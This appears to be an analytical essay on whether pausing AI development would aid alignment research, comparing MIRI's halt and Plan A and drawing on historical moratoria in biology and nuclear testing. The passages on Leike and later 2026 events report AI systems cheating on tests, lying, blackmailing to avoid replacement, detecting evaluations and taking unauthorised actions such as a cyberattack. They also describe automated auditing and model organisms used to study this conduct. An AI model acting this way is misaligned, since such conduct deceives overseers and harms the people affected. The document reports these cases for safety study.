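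The official in charge could exempt safety work from the limits, even for training runs above 10^24 operations, though either the United States or China could veto this. Critics of the draft say it would badly slow alignment research. Its defenders reply that a team short of computing power could ask for more. Scher and colleagues list government funding for safety research among the measures to begin now. But their draft reserves no computing power for it, so the speed of research during the halt would depend heavily on what a few officials chose to allow.

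Plan A's risk is that the additional freedom benefits capabilities more than safety. One sympathetic reader complained that Plan A says too little about how to make companies invest in alignment, even though the whole plan depends on solving alignment.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Belrose assumed that human researchers would do the work, but some labs hope to hand much of it to AI systems. According to Scher and colleagues, this was the goal of OpenAI's former Superalignment team and is a main focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. When they wrote in 2025, no company had published a detailed plan for it.

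AI systems may help much more with some kinds of research than with others. The LessWrong contributor who favoured a well-managed one-year pause argued that AIs were gaining research skills such as programming and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned. The contributor was less sure about research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, because the available tests of it were poor. The roadmap summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* allows for the possibility that AIs will be particularly bad at conceptual research, where answers are hard for people to check. Such AIs might enormously speed up the development of stronger models before they could take over safety research.

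If a pause began today, researchers could still use existing AI systems as assistants, so work on failures that people can already measure might continue quickly. Foundational research depends more on choosing the right problem and recognising a good answer, so humans might still have to do most of it.

A capability ceiling would slow research if smarter AIs could do better research. The same LessWrong contributor illustrated the trade-off with invented figures, in which one generation of AI makes research ten times faster at a 0.2 percent annual risk of catastrophe, and a generation two steps later makes it forty times faster at a 5 percent annual risk. For the same amount of research, the weaker AI carries about a sixth of the risk but takes four times as long, so the stronger one makes sense only if the pause will be short. The disagreement between MIRI and Plan A is similar, since they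 differ on how long they expect a treaty to hold.

Raising the limit on AI capabilities may not help above a certain level. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan that would normally stop raising it once AIs can automate both AI development and safety research. It expects that smarter but untrusted AIs would add little after that, since people would have to hold them back until humans had understood and checked their results.

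When Scher and colleagues drafted MIRI's terms for a halt in 2025, they thought existing AIs could not do much to advance AI research, so governments could concentrate on training. Amodei now says that AI systems are the main reason progress has sped up. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a halt that began now would also have to restrict what people do with existing models. Inspectors would then have to tell an AI agent looking for a training method that reduces deception from one looking for a method that raises capability.

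### Which foundational work would continue

Belrose's claim that research would stall was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, and it is true of only some kinds of foundational work.

Pure theory, such as MIRI's work on shutdown buttons, would continue during a pause. Theorists would be better off than they were before 2020, because they could check their assumptions against capable systems.

Research into what happens inside models would also continue, since both plans leave existing models in use and researchers are far from understanding them. Most work on general training methods would continue too, at least at small scale. Researchers could still test whether a method that works on a small model also works on the largest one available, but not on anything larger. Under MIRI's draft, they might wait a long time for permission to try a new method on a medium-sized model.

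A halt at today's level would stop research on failures that appear only in more capable systems, while Plan A would allow it to continue up to the ceiling. If the hardest problems appear only above the ceiling, researchers would have to solve them by theory and extrapolation in either case, the kind of work Belrose thought had gone so badly before.

The most ambitious foundational project might even become illegal. Alexander's best outcome is a new kind of AI that people can prove things about. Scher and colleagues want officials to be able to restrict research into alternatives to today's methods, because one of them might lead to superintelligence with far fewer chips. Designing a provably safe AI from scratch would count as such research, so it would need an exemption, and nobody has written one yet.

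## The argument that research is hopeless without more time

MIRI worked on alignment for about two decades before it began campaigning for a halt. Malo Bourgon explained the change in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, which is still the fullest case that alignment research will fail unless it gets more time. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. AI smarter than people may arrive soon. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for AGI was nine years.
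2. Aligning such a system is very hard, and people understand far too little about how to do it.
3. Progress has been slow, both at MIRI and elsewhere. Most other researchers work on side issues or assume the central difficulties away.
4. The field is therefore very unlikely to find a solution in time.
5. Governments might agree to stop AI development before then.

The hope that governments might act was new. MIRI had long thought a technical solution more likely than an international halt, but ChatGPT brought the subject to wide public attention. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for a worldwide moratorium in TIME, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was.

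Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us". He favoured it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, go further than some of their colleagues and think people at today's level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. In their view, humanity should first halt AI and find a way to make people smarter, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to them. If they are right, alignment research done now may be worth little even if the halt happens.

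### MIRI's own programme and the wider field

From 2013, MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 they began a set of engineering-heavy projects, which its leaders had lost faith in by 2020. This record is good evidence about MIRI's own projects but weak evidence about methods that other people have since developed on large language models. Belrose even used the failure to argue for experimental work. To argue that the whole field will fail, MIRI relies on its judgement that other researchers are avoiding the hard part of the problem.

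MIRI has distinguished between its old programme and research in general. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the basic theory of how rational agents think and act. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't support research to be done during one. The reader added that even if smarter people were going to finish the job, MIRI would presumably want to give them as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership lacked hope in Agent Foundations in particular, and that MIRI was still sponsoring some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

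Another reader thought MIRI should try to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights, which is very close to rT in the simple model. This reader thought working solely for a pause made sense only if the pause would be nearly complete and last indefinitely, and saw no clear way to achieve that.

MIRI now says more bluntly that alignment is "not on track to be solved" before companies build smarter-than-human AI, and on its page *About MIRI* it describes stopping AI development as the only reasonable response until someone solves it. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its two teams, for communications and governance, and added that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". But MIRI still needs alignment research. In their 2025 agenda, its governance researchers listed "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks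 of a halt, and wrote that ending one safely might take decades of dedicated research, most of which they expect to happen after the halt begins.

### PauseAI US and "cautious" support

In April 2026 PauseAI US held PauseCon, a conference in Washington where it trained volunteers to lobby Congress. Its leaders told them that the group "cautiously" supports some technical safety work and that it does not work with the labs. A MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity wrote an admiring account, and people argued in the comments about the word "cautiously".

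The attendee could only guess at the leaders' reasons but suggested two. Some work called safety research actually makes AI more capable, and some depends so heavily on the labs for computing power and access to models that the industry can steer it. The attendee supported many kinds of alignment research, including most work on what happens inside models, and thought them worth trying even though most would probably fail. The attendee's clearest example of work to avoid was automating AI research. Alignment may matter far more than a little extra capability, the attendee wrote, but work that mostly advances capability is still a bad idea.

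The critic thought it "insane" to treat cautious support as a moderate position. Many people who see no danger in AI will keep building it, and computing power gets cheaper every year, so a few worried researchers can't delay it much by holding back. Only an international agreement could stop it, and the critic didn't expect one. The critic therefore thought that research that might help alignment deserves full support, even if it might also help capabilities. The critic faulted the attendee's bad examples for being bad alignment research, regardless of their effect on capabilities.

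Some invented numbers show why the critic has a point. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 50,000 on making AI more capable. One more alignment researcher adds 0.1 percent to alignment work. If that person's results also advance capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher would, AI progress speeds up by only 0.002 percent. The spillover would cancel the benefit only if it equalled the work of about fifty capabilities researchers.

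A few projects may pass that mark. RLHF helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use, so caution makes sense for general training methods. There is little reason for caution with MIRI-style theory about shutdown buttons, which needs no lab access and does little to improve a product. A volunteer who heard only "cautiously" would not learn this difference.

The attendee also suggested that short timelines might explain the group's wording. If capabilities are far enough ahead, even a lot more money for alignment would probably not produce a solution in time. The critic also assumed short timelines, but concluded that alignment was what to work on.

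### Researchers who think alignment is solvable in time

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, made a detailed case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. A year earlier he had been nervous because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, was producing models that cheated on programming tests and lied. Most would also blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about this, which he now thinks aged badly.

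Leike relied mainly on automated auditing. One AI tries to get the model to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and another AI judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was much better aligned than Opus 4, from May. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost nothing after fairly simple additions to the training. Leike calls the measure "very imperfect" but the best available. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement.

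He concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He plans to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as his own team and trustworthy enough to take over that research. People could still read and understand its work, because it would be no smarter than they are. If human researchers could eventually solve the problem, this system could too, and far more quickly. By early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code.

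In a reply to Leike that deserves more attention, one reader argued that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Every stage of research involves small judgements, such as what to measure and which odd result to follow up, and people couldn't check them all. A shared blind spot could therefore affect the whole programme without anyone noticing. The danger seems greatest in foundational research, where experiments seldom settle who is right. Leike himself reported little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite considerable effort.

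Other researchers were more confident. In early 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough because models absorb an understanding of human values from their training text, and because AI has improved gradually enough for researchers to learn from many failures. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment made no further progress.

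The same article quoted two researchers whose optimism depends on what governments do. Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if governments had the will to coordinate and the world invested heavily in safety. Both could agree with MIRI that governments must act while still thinking technical work is well worth doing.

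News from later in 2026 was mixed for the optimists. In March the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Then models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two of Coxon's colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

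Less than a year earlier, Hubinger had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". These views are consistent. Good behaviour in today's models shows that researchers can correct faults they can see, and Leike's plan extends this to an AI of roughly human ability. The plan does not yet cover what that AI would do next. Leike also warned that automated research might speed up capabilities so much that little time would remain to align superintelligence. Nolan reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly expects stronger AI to help make its successors safe but also wants labs to slow down.

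### Whether governments would stop

Some people accept that alignment is very hard and work on it anyway, because they expect no pause. One LessWrong user argued in 2025 that it was more realistic to cut the risk of misalignment from about 70 percent to about 35 percent than to hope for a halt. The user expected the public to become alarmed before AGI arrived, but thought governments would keep going once they and their militaries understood what AI could do. The user also thought that so few people were working directly on the hardest problems that even a few more could matter.

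The other person in that exchange had once planned to get more people thinking seriously about those problems, but the plan had made little progress, and public opinion now seemed easier to change. This person argued that if only a long pause would be enough, you might as well try for one. Both agreed that the labs were not engaging with the hard parts of alignment.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had taken a less settled position in 2023. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if companies built powerful AI soon and stayed on their current course. He thought even decades of preparation might not be enough. If he could have decided for everyone, he would have paused AI development immediately, including improvements to chips and algorithms. But he worried that a campaign might produce only a partial pause. Researchers might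 move abroad, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on large training runs, making progress extremely fast once the ban ended. If companies could easily evade the rules, the people most worried about AI might drop out and leave its development to the least worried.

Karnofsky thought a US moratorium on larger training runs would probably do good if it had broad public support, even if officials enforced it loosely at first. He expected a pause to do harm if it rested on executive orders, had spotty enforcement and would probably end when the other party took power. He had little confidence in either opinion. In the meantime, he promoted responsible scaling policies, in which companies agree in advance on conditions under which they would pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

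Karnofsky's warning still applies to orders that a later president could cancel, but the politics have changed a lot since then. In September 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that Coxon's resignation had suddenly made it normal to say openly that AI might kill everyone. That changes what people say, but governments would still have to reach an agreement and keep it.

An agreement might also be easier to keep than people assume. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. You have a reason to race if the rival is racing, but if it is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to your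 own risk of extinction, so you may well prefer to hold back too. Each country would then have a selfish reason to keep the agreement as long as it expected the other to. This works only if both governments believe the danger is real, and Carlsmith notes that some may not.

### When campaigning is the better use of effort

Even if research alone will fail, the next person or dollar shouldn't necessarily go to campaigning, because a campaign could be just as unlikely to succeed. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* starts from a similar premise about the problems that would remain even if AI did what people intended. It argues that researchers won't solve them all in time, but pausing AI is only one of its four proposals. The others are to work out which research would help with all the problems at once, to build human-level AI assistants first and use them, and to steer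 development so that a superintelligence would be more likely to solve the problems itself.

A short calculation shows what else the argument needs. Let h be the chance of a halt long enough to matter, v the chance that AI turns out well if the halt happens, and u the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is

hv + (1 − h)u

Campaigning raises h, while research raises u, v or both. The table uses invented figures to compare two donors who both think there is a 5 percent chance of a halt.

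| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome without a halt (u) | 1% | 65% |
| Chance of a good outcome with a halt (v) | 50% | 85% |
| What a research grant adds to u and to v | 0.1 and 1 point | 1 and 1 point |
| What the grant adds overall | 0.145 points | 1 point |
| What one extra point on h adds overall | 0.49 points | 0.2 points |
| Campaigning is better if the same money adds to h | More than 0.3 points | More than 5 points |

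A campaign has to be about seventeen times as effective to satisfy the optimist as to satisfy the pessimist. This difference explains much of the disagreement between MIRI and the researchers who would rather work on alignment, even if the two groups agree about politics.

If research achieves nothing without a halt, campaigning is better whenever it raises the chance of a halt by a larger proportion than research raises v, the chance that the halt ends well. For example, if campaigning raises the chance of a halt from 5 to 6 percent, an increase of a fifth, research would have to raise v from 50 to 60 percent to match it. A low chance of a halt therefore favours campaigning in this case, provided campaigns can change that chance. Soares and Yudkowsky's view favours campaigning even more, because they expect smarter people to do the alignment work later. If today's research barely changes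 v, only campaigning could make much difference.

Nobody knows how much a campaign adds to h. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had influenced their thinking, but conceded that this had not yet led to much action. When a donor asked for evidence that its projects worked, an employee answered that MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one at length. That is a reasonable way to run an organisation, but a donor choosing between MIRI and an alignment team still can't fill in the last row of the table.

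One of MIRI's critics argued in 2024 that MIRI would get the halt it wanted only after a frightening AI incident, and that advocacy might then make no difference. The events of 2026 fit the first claim better than the second. In autumn 2026, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing rogue AI incidents, Coxon's resignation, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees. Campaigners did not cause the incidents, but they may have influenced how people understood them. Bourgon had argued in 2024 that early policy work could lay the groundwork for a response to this kind of shock.

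### Research for short timelines

Carlsmith supports a large effort to restrain AI but rejects the idea that the safety community should abandon technical work almost entirely to pursue it. He thinks making automated alignment researchers safe is extremely worthwhile even for someone who expects alignment to be difficult. Automated researchers could do far more work than people in the time available, though they too would do better with more time. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, PauseAI US's founder, Holly Elmore, called him a "sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

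Some of that time might come without a campaign. A lab that is ahead of its rivals can slow down until they catch up and use that time for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This might give researchers only a few months, which is too short to start a new field but perhaps long enough to use methods already tested.

Researchers can also build "model organisms", deliberately simple settings where a real model shows a particular kind of misalignment. In a passage that Transformer quoted, Hubinger wrote that researchers can use these to try a remedy, see whether it works and try again. The experiments can succeed within months and would still be useful during a halt.

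Foundational research may still help if timelines are short, even though it looks like the worst choice because it takes years to pay off. One supporter of MIRI's former Agent Foundations team wanted the theory ready for a brief period when AIs could speed up alignment research but weren't yet too dangerous. By then, human theorists could have stated the problems precisely and worked out how to recognise a correct answer, even if they hadn't finished the work. AIs would then have a definite goal, and people would have some way to check what the AIs produced.

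## What past moratoria did for safety research

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous work before, and these cases give some indication of whether a halt helps safety research and whether that research has to be ready beforehand. Safety research meant something different in each case. When molecular biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, they needed ways to keep altered bacteria inside the laboratory. When the US government stopped funding some virus studies in 2014, virologists needed to know how likely an accident was. When the nuclear powers stopped test explosions in 1958, they needed to detect secret ones.

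### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They usually copied the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the step that would have put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

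Gene splicing soon became much easier, and in 1973 worried researchers asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop such molecules spreading. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop containment methods and write guidelines.

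The people calling for the halt were therefore also asking for the safety research, and the halt would stop their own work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to make gene splicing practical, were not on Berg's original committee but chose to sign, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

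Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and NIH paid most of the cost. Until then they had mostly discussed physical containment, such as airlocks and safety cabinets. On the second day, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment, which means working with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers who studied lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer version on paper. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, proposed an *E. coli* that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped and volunteered to build it, as Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported.

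So the safety research was only partly ready. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that work on weakened strains was already in progress and could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". But Curtiss's strain, χ1776, wasn't ready until 1976. It couldn't build its cell wall without a chemical that researchers supplied in the laboratory, and bile salts in the gut killed it. In later tests, it failed to colonise even germ-free rats and mice, which have weak immune defences and no gut bacteria to compete with it.

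The scientists ended the halt before they had these strains. On the last morning, Brenner asked for a show of hands on a sentence saying that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen, who complained that he hadn't seen the wording, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted the moratorium lifted without the detailed restrictions under discussion.

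The statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of protection. Scientists needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to move DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. To clone DNA from mammals, they needed a better-equipped laboratory and a weakened host strain. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, had to wait. These terms gave biologists a strong reason to finish the safety research, because they couldn't work on mammalian genes without a weakened strain.

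NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them faster as knowledge improved. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

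NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, after experiments with it had caused no harm. Curtiss had by then decided that work with the standard laboratory strain, K-12, was harmless, and according to the National Library of Medicine, he called for looser rules on it. The reassuring evidence came mostly after research had resumed. Fredrickson observed that the experiments scientists had forbidden as possibly dangerous were the ones that would eventually answer their questions. Belrose has a similar worry about an AI pause. The biologists avoided this problem by halting briefly and then allowing the safer experiments first.

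The controversy did use up time that might have gone to science. Fredrickson estimated that it took between a third and a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978. At a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, scientists also feared that paying for safer laboratories would leave less money for research grants.

Campaigners and researchers in this case were largely the same people. Science for the People, an activist group, sent the conference an open letter, written by bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, demanding that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. But some of the hazard research needed different skills. Berg and colleagues admitted that molecular biologists did not normally study how bacteria survive in the wild, and they asked for joint projects with people who did.

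### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve in nature. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands, for example, had used US funding for experiments on how bird flu might start to spread between people.

In 2014, accidents with anthrax, bird flu and other agents at US government laboratories raised doubts about safety at even the best institutions. That October, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them through the air. MERS, a respiratory disease, had killed over a third of the people known to have caught it. The government said the pause would end when it adopted a new policy, which it expected to do in less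 than a year but which took 38 months.

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and the final count was 21. The U.S. Government said in November that it had stopped contract work outright and that the pause on existing grants was voluntary.

The pause immediately stopped some protective research. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, was adapting the MERS virus to make mice ill, because researchers can't test a vaccine or drug on an animal that doesn't get sick. Baric told NPR that the adapted virus was less able to infect human cells. But the rule covered work that made a virus more harmful to any mammal, so the experiments had to stop.

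Officials could exempt work from the pause if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. By mid-December they had exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). The pause had delayed the mouse studies by about two months. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, had agreed that the MERS work should resume. By 2017 there were ten exemptions, five for flu and five for MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017), citing the *New York Times*. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the other eleven studies were "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, citing *Science*.

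Meanwhile, NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, $1.1 million to analyse the risks and benefits. The report was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, and a bioethicist wrote a separate paper on the ethics. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained of having less than a month to comment and covered only one chapter.

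Gryphon compared altered viruses with natural ones. It estimated that if researchers changed a recent seasonal flu strain so that people's existing immunity no longer recognised it, an outbreak would be two to three times as likely to escape local control and could cause ten times as many deaths worldwide if it did. Multiplying the two gives a risk 20 to 30 times as high. The calculation doesn't show how large the original risk was, so it can't settle whether the experiment is worth doing.

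Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, told a National Academies meeting in February 2016 why the team could not rigorously estimate the absolute risk. Most laboratory accidents start with human error, but Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, reported finding very little data on how often people in biology laboratories make mistakes. The team had figures for animal bites but had to borrow from other industries for most other errors. Casagrande called for new research on human error in laboratories, with at least as much investment as the nuclear, chemical and transport industries make. Gryphon also interviewed 86 researchers, officials and company representatives. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) reports what they said about the practical effects of different policies, but the interviews could not supply the missing accident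 rates.

Researchers could have started collecting those rates during the pause, but the government had planned a review of existing knowledge and budgeted for little else. Its biosecurity advisory board finished its work in May 2016 (NSABB 2016), and the new policy came 19 months later.

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* tied the end of the pause to a new review framework, which the health department issued in December 2017. Under the framework, a federal panel vetted each risky proposal, and researchers had to show that no safer method would work as well. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quoted Collins saying this was not "a particularly significant change". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading critic of the experiments, called it "a small step forward".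 Officials had agreed on a procedure for reviewing the experiments but still did not know how dangerous they were.

In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend risky pathogen research again. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A policy issued in summer 2026 bars funding for seven kinds of experiment and keeps the 40 projects suspended. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks this policy could be either too loose or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) says other supporters of regulation fear its vague wording will add to the confusion.

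The critics here were also scientists, and some did a kind of safety research. Lipsitch, for instance, had calculated the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. But unlike the signatories of 1974, they were mostly asking other people to stop work, which may help explain why the arguments over scope went on for years.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In the 1950s, campaigners against nuclear testing worried mainly about radioactive fallout. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists and presented them to the United Nations in January 1958. American officials worried that the Soviet Union would sign a ban and then test underground, where an explosion produces a tremor much like a small earthquake.

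That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to roughly 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They relied heavily on data from a single underground test. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn. Data from the last American underground tests before the halt suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity.

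Research on detecting underground nuclear tests was far from ready, but the test-ban negotiations gave the US government a reason to pay for it. In 1959 an official panel recommended a large research programme, and the Defense Department funded one called Vela Uniform. Funding for American seismology, until then a small academic field, increased many times over. The government also began installing standard seismographs around the world, eventually about 120 in some 60 countries.

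The halt also kept seismologists from running their best experiment, which was to set off nuclear explosions and measure the tremors. To test Latter's idea, researchers used chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine. The muffling worked on that scale, but they did not try it with a nuclear device until 1966. A pause could likewise keep AI researchers from running their best experiments.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed two weeks later. France, which never joined the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Seismologists kept working on detecting underground tests, and their methods later helped governments verify limits on them.

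Campaigners and seismologists were mostly different people with different funding. Pauling's campaign depended on volunteers, while the seismologists had defence contracts. Frank Press, a leading seismologist working on detection, ran a laboratory at Pauling's university, but neither could easily have done the other's job. A few physicists, such as Hans Bethe, both favoured a ban and advised the government on whether it could detect cheating.

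It is hard to say how much the campaign helped seismology, because governments had their own reasons to negotiate, including the cost of the arms race. But the Defense Department would have had much less use for the research if nobody had been discussing a ban. In terms of the simple model, pressure for a halt probably increased both r, the number of research teams, and T, the time available.

### Readiness mattered less than a plan

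| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Nuclear testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | 7 months | 38 months | 34 months |
| Was safety research ready? | Partly, with weakened strains in progress | No, almost no data on human error | No, very few underground tests to learn from |
| Who paid? | Mainly NIH | NIH | US Defense Department |
| Effect on that research | Faster work on containment | A review, and a brief stop to some protective work | Far more money, but no nuclear experiments |
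| What ended the halt? | A vote for graded safeguards | A new review procedure | Soviet tests |

A halt can be useful even if no research is ready to fill it. The nuclear testing moratorium helped create a large research programme in seismology, though much of the programme's value came after testing resumed. The recombinant DNA halt was far too short for anyone to finish a weakened bacterial strain, but it brought the right people together, and the rules that followed gave them an incentive to build one.

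The gain-of-function pause fits the claim better. It lasted five times as long as the biologists' moratorium and left the central question about as uncertain as before. The main difference was that it came with no programme of experiments. Berg's letter had asked for one from the start, and the Geneva talks soon made it obvious that one was needed.

The past moratoria give less support to the view that safety research is hopeless without a long halt. Biologists did most of their safety work while research continued under restrictions, which supports a plan that lets capabilities rise in steps, such as Plan A, more than a complete stop. But this approach worked because the early experiments were mild enough to learn from, and MIRI thinks that will not be true of the most advanced AI.

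All three halts also ended before safety researchers had settled the main question. Anyone planning an AI pause should expect pressure to end it early and should decide in advance which research has to come first.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and these three are famous. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* describes Asilomar as a byword for scientists reaching agreement on a difficult subject, and *Asilomar Case Summary* points to a comparison with geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate. Historians have much less to say about proposed halts that nobody followed. The cases show what can happen once a halt begins, but most campaigns may never achieve one, and a failed campaign could still take people and money away from research.

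No one knows what would have happened without the halts, either. Biologists were already discussing safer hosts in 1974, and some would probably have built them anyway.

People who accept the analogy with AI usually use it to argue that a halt is possible. The 2023 open letter named gain-of-function research and human cloning among the technologies that society had paused. The gain-of-function case is a weak precedent for stopping an industry. The moratorium covered 21 projects, nearly half of which got exemptions, and applied to only one source of funding. Privately funded work could continue, though Lipsitch wanted the moratorium to cover it too.

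Berg gave one of the best reasons to doubt that Asilomar could be repeated. In 2008 he wrote that scientists in public institutions should agree on rules early, because once company scientists dominate a field it is too late. In 1974 Berg could fit most of the leading researchers into one conference and choose whom to invite, and nearly all of them depended on public grants. Drug companies came later. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, Fornell (1977) passed on a press report that Upjohn and Abbott were planning experiments with *E. coli*, some of them using Curtiss's weakened strain. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, already have billions of dollars at stake, and no single funder can make them stop.

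AI may be easier to halt than gene splicing in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can try to track. A competent biology laboratory could splice genes with fairly ordinary equipment. Nuclear testing is a closer parallel, since both sides had to verify what a rival was doing with large and unusual equipment. But a test ban didn't require either side to give up the weapons it already had, and governments may see a halt to AI as a bigger sacrifice.

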